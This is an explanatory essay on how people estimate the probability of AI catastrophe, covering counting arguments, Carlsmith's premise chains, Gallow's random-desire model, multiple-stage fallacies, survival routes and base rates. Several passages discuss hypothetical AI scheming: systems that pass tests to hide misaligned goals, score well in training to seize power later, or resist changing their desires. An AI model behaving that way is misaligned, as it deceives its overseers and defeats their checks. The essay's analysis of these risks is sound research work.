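In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, learns from examples. To do well on new examples, it has to learn a fairly specific rule, whereas a network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones. This means there are many more ways to memorise than to learn the rule. The parallel argument concludes that training should nearly always produce networks that memorise.

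They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 992 problems. If we chose at random from all the ways of answering that get those 992 right, our choice would on average get only one in 19,999 of the other problems right. The share of choices that got more than half of them right would be too small for ordinary software to calculate. Yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen. Larger networks usually do better on new examples, even though they have more ways to get them wrong.

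Tom Goldstein and his colleagues deliberately trained networks that memorised their training examples, getting nearly all of them right but doing no better than chance on new ones. Small changes to the settings of a network that did well on new examples would produce many of these memorising networks. Ordinary training still produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible outcomes gives no evidence about what training will produce. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low needs its own evidence. They note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle sign that it could now escape. This is relevant, but they discuss it only briefly, and it seems too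 little to justify odds of 1,000 to 1 against scheming.

Scheming would also be harder to detect than memorising. Engineers can detect memorisation by testing a network on new examples, and they have spent decades finding ways to prevent it. A schemer would try to pass such tests, so engineers might not learn that anything had gone wrong.

Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that the week before, Bob could have chosen from 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting the options would have misled us about that outing, but Carlsmith doubts that this should much change what we think about the restaurant. Similarly, he thinks it would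 have been reasonable to take memorisation seriously before anyone had tested it, and that the fact that it did not happen does not show that scheming is unlikely.

The restaurant example is persuasive partly because restaurants need customers. A city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably has many people who like Chinese food, so the count is some evidence of Bob's tastes. The number of goals that could lead to scheming does not provide the same kind of evidence about what training favours.

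Carlsmith argues more convincingly that counting arguments are for people who lack other evidence. If Belrose and Pope have evidence that training works against schemers, he would rather discuss that, since it could easily outweigh the count. He suggests that networks learn rules because training favours simplicity, but that preference might not favour honest systems. A schemer can have a very simple goal, though it also needs extra reasoning to deceive people.

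In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, other critics took up Evan Hubinger's objection that Belrose and Pope should have counted the versions of a network rather than the ways of answering. Suppose a tiny network has 20 settings, each either on or off. If a rule for addition needs five of them fixed, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, versions of the network add correctly. If memorising the examples needs 15 fixed, only five are free and only 32 versions memorise, so by this count training should find the rule.

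This avoids the false prediction, but the answer now depends on how many settings a schemer would need. One reader asked what counting still contributes once simpler possibilities get more weight, and gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time.

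### Bertrand's chord and the goals of AI

In 2026, a participant in a seminar on superintelligence applied Bertrand's paradox to AI. Counting arguments reduce the complicated minds of future systems to something simpler, such as a space of goals, much as a map flattens the Earth. Some maps make Greenland look almost as big as Africa, and dangerous goals may likewise seem to take up most of the space only because of how someone describes it. The participant thought that "random" means nothing here without some knowledge of the process that produces the goals.

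A commenter replied that the choice of description hardly matters, because friendly goals will be a tiny part of almost any space of possible goals unless someone deliberately builds human values into it. The participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments and said it was open to the same objection.

The commenter then suggested a more concrete count, of every possible combination of settings for one enormous network. A few combinations would produce a superintelligence, and very few of those would be friendly. The participant agreed that this was a more reasonable place to start, but compared it to DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would produce one with legs. But legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution selects for them. Nobody knows how hard it is to make a training process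 that selects as reliably for not killing people.

The participant and the commenter ended up closer than they first seemed. The participant agreed that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence is weaker the less the counting resembles how engineers actually train AI. The commenter made up some figures on the spot to show how training might change the odds. A random superintelligent network would have an astronomically small chance of being friendly. Learning from human text might raise this to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. If the real numbers are anything like that, the final estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about training and very little on the initial count.

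### Attempts to repair the principle

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem has a single answer. The problem does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if someone moves the circle slightly or makes it a little larger. Only one of the three methods meets this condition, and it gives one half. Jaynes and a colleague threw broom straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and the results fitted his answer.

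Jaynes's method fits the thrown straws because a person throwing from a distance cannot aim precisely enough for small changes to the circle to matter. Someone who instead spins a pointer twice to choose two points on the circumference will get one third. The method therefore works when we know which changes would make no difference, and nobody has identified such changes for AI goals.

A similar argument applies to the cubes. If the answer should not depend on the unit of measurement, we should spread our credence evenly over orders of magnitude, which gives the same result for lengths and volumes. But the answer then depends on the size of the smallest cube. If its side is a hundredth of a foot, the chance that the next cube's side is half a foot or less is 85%, and if it is a thousandth of a foot, the chance is 90%. This argument also does not justify the 7% estimate of AI risk, because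 a probability has no unit of measurement to change.

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed a different restriction, which Belrose and Pope discuss. If one quantity explains another, we should apply the principle only to the first. If the factory cuts its cubes to a chosen length, the length explains the volume, so we should treat lengths as equally likely, and the answer is one half. If it pours a chosen amount of metal into adjustable moulds, the volume explains the length, and the answer is one eighth. The rule gives a definite answer only if we know how the factory works.

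For AI, the question is whether goals explain behaviour. If an AI stored its goal in a separate part, and the rest of the system worked to achieve whatever goal was there, Huemer's rule might allow us to treat possible goals as equally likely. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces systems like this. They think an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and that a "goal" is our summary of those habits. Carlsmith replied that people's goals do seem to explain what they do, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there.

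Even if Carlsmith is right about this, Huemer's rule does not clearly support counting goals. Training explains which goals an AI has, so under the rule we should start from the factors that explain the results of training, including the network's initial values, its training examples and the behaviour that engineers reward. Engineers usually set the initial values with a random number generator, so we can know their probabilities without the principle of indifference. The difficulty is working out how training changes those values.

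### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow states a prior over an AI's desires and calculates what follows, whereas most counting arguments leave their assumptions vague. He challenges Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI with almost any goal would want to survive, improve itself and acquire resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom took this as a reason to think catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

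Gallow imagines a perfectly rational AI called Sia, and uses a number to represent how much Sia would like each complete way the world could go. He assumes that we expect the same number for every world, that each number is as likely to be above this expected value as below it by the same amount, and that learning the number for one world gives us no information about the others. He doubts that real AI systems will have random desires, but supposes that they will to see whether Bostrom's conclusion follows.

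Given any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are easier to predict. If an action is certain to lead to one world, its value to Sia is the value of that world, which may be very high or very low. If it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, its value is the average of four numbers, and high and low values tend to cancel out. When the values of worlds follow a bell curve, the value of an action has a spread proportional to

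√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where each *p* is the probability that the action leads to a particular world. This is 1 for the certain action and √(4 × 1/16), or one half, for the other. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

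Gallow also proves that if Sia has *n* options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. If leaving people alone is one of three options, its chance is at least one in four. If it is one of 20, the minimum falls to about one in 500,000. So even with an explicit prior over desires, the result depends on how we divide up Sia's possible actions.

When Sia makes a series of choices, it also tends to keep its present desires and to keep its options open. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that would make it take the first prize. Changing is best only if Sia prefers taking the first prize with new desires to taking either prize with its present ones. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn from the same bell curve, this happens one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three. As for keeping options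 open, if Sia sees ten prizes one after another and can take only one, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is not the first, so it will probably wait.

Gallow concludes that the tendencies he found support Bostrom only weakly at best. He points out that keeping options open can mean risking death. He imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if Sia survives, leads to the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so Sia will probably risk its life. He adds that an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

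Readers of *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* thought Gallow had made Bostrom's claim look weaker than it is. One compared two plans of a million steps each. The first makes a million small changes to the world. The second starts by improving Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Gallow proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan. But the reader objected that nearly all of Sia's *best* plans could still begin by improving its technology, and that the first move is what matters to Bostrom. Gallow replied to an earlier version of this objection that a powerful first move is more likely because more plans start with one, but less likely because the results of those plans are less predictable. He did not know which effect would be larger.

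Other readers rejected the assumption that knowing Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict whether Sia likes another. Under that assumption, Sia might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one, but under real goals, similar worlds usually have similar value. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also defends a more limited version of Bostrom's claim. It argues that such results are more likely to predict what AI systems do if those systems could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

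### What training selects

One reader of Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over AI goals is the one that real training produces. In principle, engineers could measure it by training the same system 1,000 times and counting how often it turns out to be a schemer. But they cannot do this for systems that nobody has built, and they would need a way to recognise a schemer that was hiding its goal.

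Existing systems offer some evidence. In an experiment described in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Training did produce the wrong goal, as pessimists fear, but moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels corrected it, even though countless other wrong goals would also have fitted the new examples. The researchers could make the correction because the mistake was easy to see once they moved the coin.

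Carlsmith also considers how training might turn an AI into a schemer. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which tends to improve its score. Suppose engineers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each exercise, but it comes to want round gold objects in general. Training could improve its score by changing its goal to gold coins. Training could also make the AI want round gold objects for all time, which might lead it to score well now so that it could take power later. Because so many goals could lead to scheming, one of them may be only a small change away. But training has already pushed the AI towards the intended goal, so that goal may be just as close.

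Training changes an AI in small steps, which is another obstacle to scheming. If a half-formed plan to deceive people does nothing for an AI's score, training does not favor developing it further. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection to the idea that training would create schemers in this way, but he does not rule out that training could produce them gradually. He also thinks an AI might acquire a long-term goal by accident and start scheming once it understood its situation, without training having to build the plan step by step.

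## How chains of uncertain steps produce low or high totals

Besides counting possible futures, another way to turn ignorance into a number is to break catastrophe into steps, give each a probability and multiply. Someone with no idea about any of the steps might give each one 50%. If catastrophe requires four of them, its probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If survival instead requires four things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of survival is about 6% and that of catastrophe is about 94%.

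| Steps | Probability of each | Catastrophe, if it requires every step | Catastrophe, if survival requires every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 90% | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 34.9% | 65.1% |

The gap between low and high totals comes from two different claims about the world, not from wording. "Catastrophe requires A and B" means the same as "we survive if A or B fails", so both give the same total. A plane that can fly on any one of its four engines stays up unless all four fail, whereas a chain breaks if any one link does. People who multiply probabilities have to decide which of these AI resembles, and their ignorance about each step doesn't help them decide.

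### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier premises were true. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans.

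| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
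| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained each figure but called them all subjective and unstable. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human power. When he tried low and high figures throughout, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worried that he had discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already took the danger seriously.

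In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. Certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably become more worried about the later steps too. The first premise now looks much more likely than 65%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites a median forecast of 2032 for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, which is a harder standard than Carlsmith's.

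A chain can at least show where people disagree. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, for a total of about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on whether the technology will arrive by 2070, but by almost five on whether misaligned systems, once in use, would disempower humanity. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether people could stop such systems.

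### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky objected to this way of estimating. His example was an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

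Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply stage probabilities often forget to assume that the earlier stages have already happened, or overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages. The market's 74% implied about 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later discussion, allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable at the start. Silver more likely erred by leaving the last two stages at 50% even assuming Trump had passed the first four.

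Suppose catastrophe requires four steps, and advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each step has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the earlier steps have all happened, the third has an 89% chance and the fourth 90%. The chance of all four is about 33%, more than five times the 6% obtained by multiplying the four 50% chances together.

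The same correction lowers the pessimistic chain's estimate of catastrophe. If survival requires four things to go right, and they depend on a common cause in the same way, the chance of survival is also 33%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 94% to 67%.

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky had criticised, had used a long chain of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. He replied that his figure for each step already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. The person who reposted the exchange still doubted that anyone could properly adjust some 30 steps for earlier successes. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well.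 If they did, it would probably be for a reason that also improved the odds of most later steps, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry.

*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the opposite mistake, which is failing to multiply independent chances at all. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks will get through all ten only 35% of the time. Carlsmith similarly argued in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that people who refuse to split up a claim may not notice how much it requires. He checked his estimate by using fewer premises and by asking about survival instead of catastrophe, and got about the same answer. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

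Even someone who avoids all the mistakes Yudkowsky describes should not put much trust in a long chain of vague concepts. Two readers can disagree about what counts as "strong incentives" or "much harder", and one reader can use a loose meaning in one step and a strict meaning in the next, so the steps no longer fit together. Errors in the credences also compound. If each of six credences is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If a person's mood or circle of friends pushes every credence the same way, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 11.

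### Many ways to fail

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He thinks survival, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. He lists more than a dozen requirements, including that a leading organisation has enough time to make its system safe, that researchers see every lethal problem well in advance, and that managers can tell real solutions from fake ones.

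Soares expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He conceded that the items are correlated and that success at some could make up for failure at others, so humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also conceded that, however many problems he lists, the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about how competently people will deal with AI. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about this, and cites the American government's early handling of Covid-19, when it banned private testing.

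His estimate therefore depends much more on this one judgement than on the length of his list. Someone who gives humanity a 30% chance of handling AI competently, and thinks competence would almost guarantee survival, cannot put the chance of catastrophe much above 70%.

titotal, the blogger who extrapolated the terrorism data, complained that Soares took it for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity and did not even list this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is far from the limit of what is possible. He pointed out that only a year passed between a program's first win against a Go professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, since a Go program can learn by playing itself, while an AI trying to take over the world would have to deal with physical things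 and with people who resist it.

People who list many routes to catastrophe can overestimate the total, just as Silver underestimated his. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this happens when someone slightly overestimates the probability of each route and adds them up. Ten mutually exclusive routes at 5% each come to 50%, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the total is 10%. The post notes that people rarely do this sum. They usually just call the case for doom "disjunctive", so nobody can check the figures they have in mind. Growiec and Prettner also make a counting argument, writing that there is only one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong.

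*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related complaint about Carlsmith. The reviewer thinks people give lower estimates of the risk when they ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe than when they ask how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The difference matters less for a question with a deadline, such as Carlsmith's, because his catastrophe has not happened if people in 2070 are still in charge but not yet safe.

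### Estimating from the routes to survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival but reach a different structure from Soares. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
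- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough for humanity to survive, so humanity is like the plane with four engines. The chance of destruction is the chance that there is no technical plateau, multiplied by the chance that a ban fails if there is no plateau, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not AI gaining political control while leaving people free in their personal lives. They also look thousands of years ahead, so their figures should be higher than Carlsmith's for 2070 even if he and they agree about everything else.

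They calculate the result for several imaginary people. Each credence in the table assumes that the routes to its left have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
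| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%, because they think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save us must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will save us if the plateaus don't, to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

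They argue for lower credences by raising problems for each route. AI has improved predictably as developers used more computing power, and even AI with only human ability might be dangerous if millions of copies ran the economy and weapons. A ban would have to hold worldwide even though every country would stand to gain from breaking it. AI systems might compete with people for resources, and more powerful systems need more reliable safeguards. These problems are reasons to lower each credence, but they do not show by how much. The figures in the table are only illustrations.

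The conclusion is also sensitive to small changes. Someone who gives every route 53% instead of 50% gets a total below 5%, and at 69% the total is below 1%. Both of these route probabilities are well below the strong optimist's 90%.

The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out another weakness. His reply described a future with many misaligned superhuman systems, none of which can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this as a kind of oversight, though humans would not be the overseers. If they overlooked this or any other route to survival when choosing their credences, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is too high. A fifth route with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25%. Dung therefore thinks their method gives an upper bound. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without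 all six of his premises being true. Dung recommends using both methods and checking that the lower bound does not exceed the upper bound.

In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their total is an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth route, but they doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. This works for parties because people know from experience why friends miss them. We have no such experience of civilisations surviving extremely powerful AI. Both bounds also depend on reasonable credences for the listed steps. If Carlsmith assigned too high a probability to his premises, the true probability of catastrophe could be below his "lower bound".

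### How most combinations can be low

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Alex Bates used Carlsmith's chain to argue for a much lower figure. He asked 42 people from the AI risk community how likely each step was, assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, close to the 23.2% they gave on average when asked for the total directly. Yet his headline estimate is 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

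He reached this result by treating the answers to each question as a spread of possible values and looking at the totals that different combinations produce. Suppose half the people in a survey give 90% for each of four steps and the other half give 10%. There are 16 equally likely ways to pick one answer for each step. Eleven of them include at least two low answers and give a total below 1%. Only one gives a high total, 66%, because a single low answer is enough to pull the total down.

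Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. They wanted to know how likely it is that there are none nearby, which depends heavily on the spread of the estimates. Even if the average estimate is a million civilisations, there may be a large chance that the true number is zero.

A person's credence in an AI catastrophe should still be the average of the possible totals, which is 6.25% in the example, even though most of those totals are below 1%. Likewise, if Bates picks the value for each step in his survey separately, the average of all the totals is still the product of the average answers, 18.7%. A figure as low as 1.6% requires a kind of average that gives low totals much more weight.

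Picking the answer to each step separately also mixes answers from people who disagree. In the example, a worried person's four answers multiply to 66% and a sceptic's to 0.01%. These totals average 33%, five times the figure from mixing their answers. The effect was probably small in Bates's survey, since the direct estimates averaged only a little more than the product.

Bates acknowledges that his result depends on catastrophe requiring every step. He does not call the risk negligible, and writes that if a doctor told him donating bone marrow carried a 1.6% chance of death, he would have to think very hard about it.

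### Two ways to average

The choice of average matters most when estimates are far apart. Suppose you give equal weight to 0.1% and 20%, close to the estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's joint project. The ordinary mean is 10.05%. To find the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the two, take the square root and convert back. The odds are 1/999 and 1/4, so

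√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

The mean is right if you think one of the two figures is the true chance but do not know which. Suppose two urns hold 1,000 balls each, with one black ball in the first and 200 in the second. If you toss a coin to choose an urn and then draw a ball, the chance that it is black is 10.05%. Someone who bet as though the chance were 1.6% would lose money over many rounds.

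The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the figures are the opinions of two people who each know something the other does not. It has the advantage that the order of the calculation makes no difference. Suppose both people learn something that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming. With the geometric mean, you get about 6% whether you combine their estimates before or after they take the news into account. With equal weights, the ordinary mean gives 31% if you combine them first and 25% if you combine them afterwards. (With the urns this problem goes away, because the news should also change how likely you think each urn is.)

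The geometric mean is also sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the ordinary mean stays near 10%, while the geometric mean drops to 0.05%. This sensitivity is reasonable if the sceptic has good evidence for the lower figure, but it also lets one overconfident person decide the result. A single answer of zero makes the combined estimate zero, and Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% before he could convert them to odds.

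For the two groups in the joint project, the choice depends on why they disagree. If one side is right about how AI works and the other is wrong, a reader who cannot tell which should estimate about 10%. A reader who thinks each side has evidence the other has overlooked has some reason to go lower, but how much lower depends on how good the sceptics' evidence is.

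## Whether past survival makes safety the default expectation

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from history. In the Forecasting Research Institute's joint project, the sceptical and concerned groups disagreed about which historical base rate applies to AI. The sceptical group tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

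### Why "nothing much will happen" is a good forecast

People have often predicted disaster and have usually been wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Someone who dismissed every such warning would usually have been right, even without knowing anything about farming or computers.

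Forecasting research gives some support to expecting past patterns to continue. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper, compared short-term predictions from a 2022 contest with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

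The sceptic's argument is more than complacency, because many failed warnings came from clever people with a plausible account of how the disaster would happen. A plausible account of an AI catastrophe is weak evidence if people can produce one just as easily for disasters that never come.

### Laplace's rule

An event that has never happened could still happen, so a record of no catastrophes does not justify a probability of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

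(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Laplace's formula in effect adds two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. Laplace assumed that the event has a fixed but unknown rate, which at first is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Each trial without the event makes low rates more probable, and the formula averages the possible rates, weighting each by its updated probability.

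In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined an optimist who counts a hundred major inventions since people began farming. Humanity survived every one, so the optimist puts the base rate at roughly 0%. Laplace's rule gives 1/102, or just under 1%, for the next invention. That is low for a single invention, but the risk accumulates, and the same reasoning gives a chance of about 50% that at least one of the next hundred will kill everyone.

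The 1% also depends on which inventions people count. A historian who finds a thousand major inventions gets 0.1%, and one who counts only the ten that most changed how people live gets 8%. It also depends on Laplace's starting assumption, which again applies the principle of indifference and treats all rates as equally likely. Someone who instead spreads their credence evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million to 100%, starts with an average estimate of 7% and ends up at about 0.1% after a hundred safe inventions.

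### Successor species

Alexander then imagined an opponent of the optimist, who says that a sapient species has created a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. For twelve cases out of twelve, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 13/14, or 93%, that the next successor will do the same. Alexander used the example to show how easily someone can find a competing base rate, and he offered no fossil evidence for it.

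The fossil record only partly supports this argument. All the earlier human species are extinct, but it is often unclear why. Some may have evolved into their successors rather than been wiped out by them. Fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for nearly half a million years, a long time for one species to take to wipe out another. Neanderthals are the best-known case of a human species that disappeared after modern humans arrived. But they were our cousins rather than our ancestors, their brains were about as large as ours, and most people alive today carry some of their DNA. Even the count of twelve earlier species depends on how anthropologists classify the fossils. If successors wiped out their predecessors in six of the twelve cases, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next successor will do the same. If they did so in three,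 the chance is 29%.

The concerned forecasters in the joint project used a better-documented example, the loss of large mammals on most continents. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the evidence. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most large mammals in the Americas and Australia died out. According to the scientific review he relied on, humans were the main cause in many places, and a changing climate made the losses worse. Africa lost the fewest large mammals, probably because its animals had evolved alongside humans.

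Steinhardt also explains that most predators do not wipe out their prey because the prey evolve defences and a predator that eats nearly all of its prey starves. Humans escaped both limits because they moved quickly into new lands and could live on many different foods. An AI system that did not depend on people and improved faster than they could adapt would also escape both limits. But Steinhardt found no study of whether intelligent species are more likely than others to cause extinctions, and many mammals survived the arrival of humans.

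Humanity could also suffer an AI catastrophe without going extinct, if it ended up in the position gorillas are in now. Gorillas still exist, but whether they continue to exist depends mostly on what people decide.

### Reference class tennis

| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Chance for the next case, by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 | 0 | 1% |
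| Only the ten that most changed how people live | 10 | 0 | 8% |
| Successor species, all of which displaced their predecessors | 12 | 12 | 93% |
| Successor species, if half displaced their predecessors | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Successor species, if a quarter did | 12 | 3 | 29% |

People on the forum LessWrong call this back-and-forth "reference class tennis" and, according to Alexander, think it is best avoided because neither side can win. He thinks choosing a base rate for AI is as hard as any other way of estimating the risk, because it requires arguing that one reference class is better than another.

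A reference class is more useful if its members share whatever produced the outcome. Humanity survived steam engines and vaccines because these technologies had no aims of their own, people could stop using them, and most of the harm they did was local enough for people to learn from it. Successor species acted for themselves and competed with their predecessors for the same food and land, and their predecessors had no way to stop them. The better class for AI therefore depends on whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours and whether people will be able to stop them, so using a base rate does not avoid those questions.

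The cases should also be independent. A dozen related species that lived through the same climate changes, many on the same continent, provide much less evidence than a dozen unrelated trials would. The inventions are more varied, but most are much less like an AI that can outthink people.

Someone who cannot choose between the classes can give each a weight. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% for the inventions and 93% for the successor species, a 90% weight on the inventions gives an overall chance of about 10%, and a 99% weight gives about 2%. Nearly all of the 10% comes from the successor species, so anyone defending an estimate of 1% has to be very confident that AI belongs with the inventions.

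### How often catastrophes have happened

Steinhardt instead collected history's worst events and looked for what they had in common. He found 11 since 1500 that had killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which works out to about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Events ten times as deadly appeared to be about a tenth as common. That implies a 0.2% chance each year of an event that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

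Few events have been nearly that deadly, so the 10% figure depends partly on the curve Steinhardt fitted to smaller ones. In *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander doubted that anything in recorded history had killed a tenth of humanity within five years. He noted that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20%, but over several decades.

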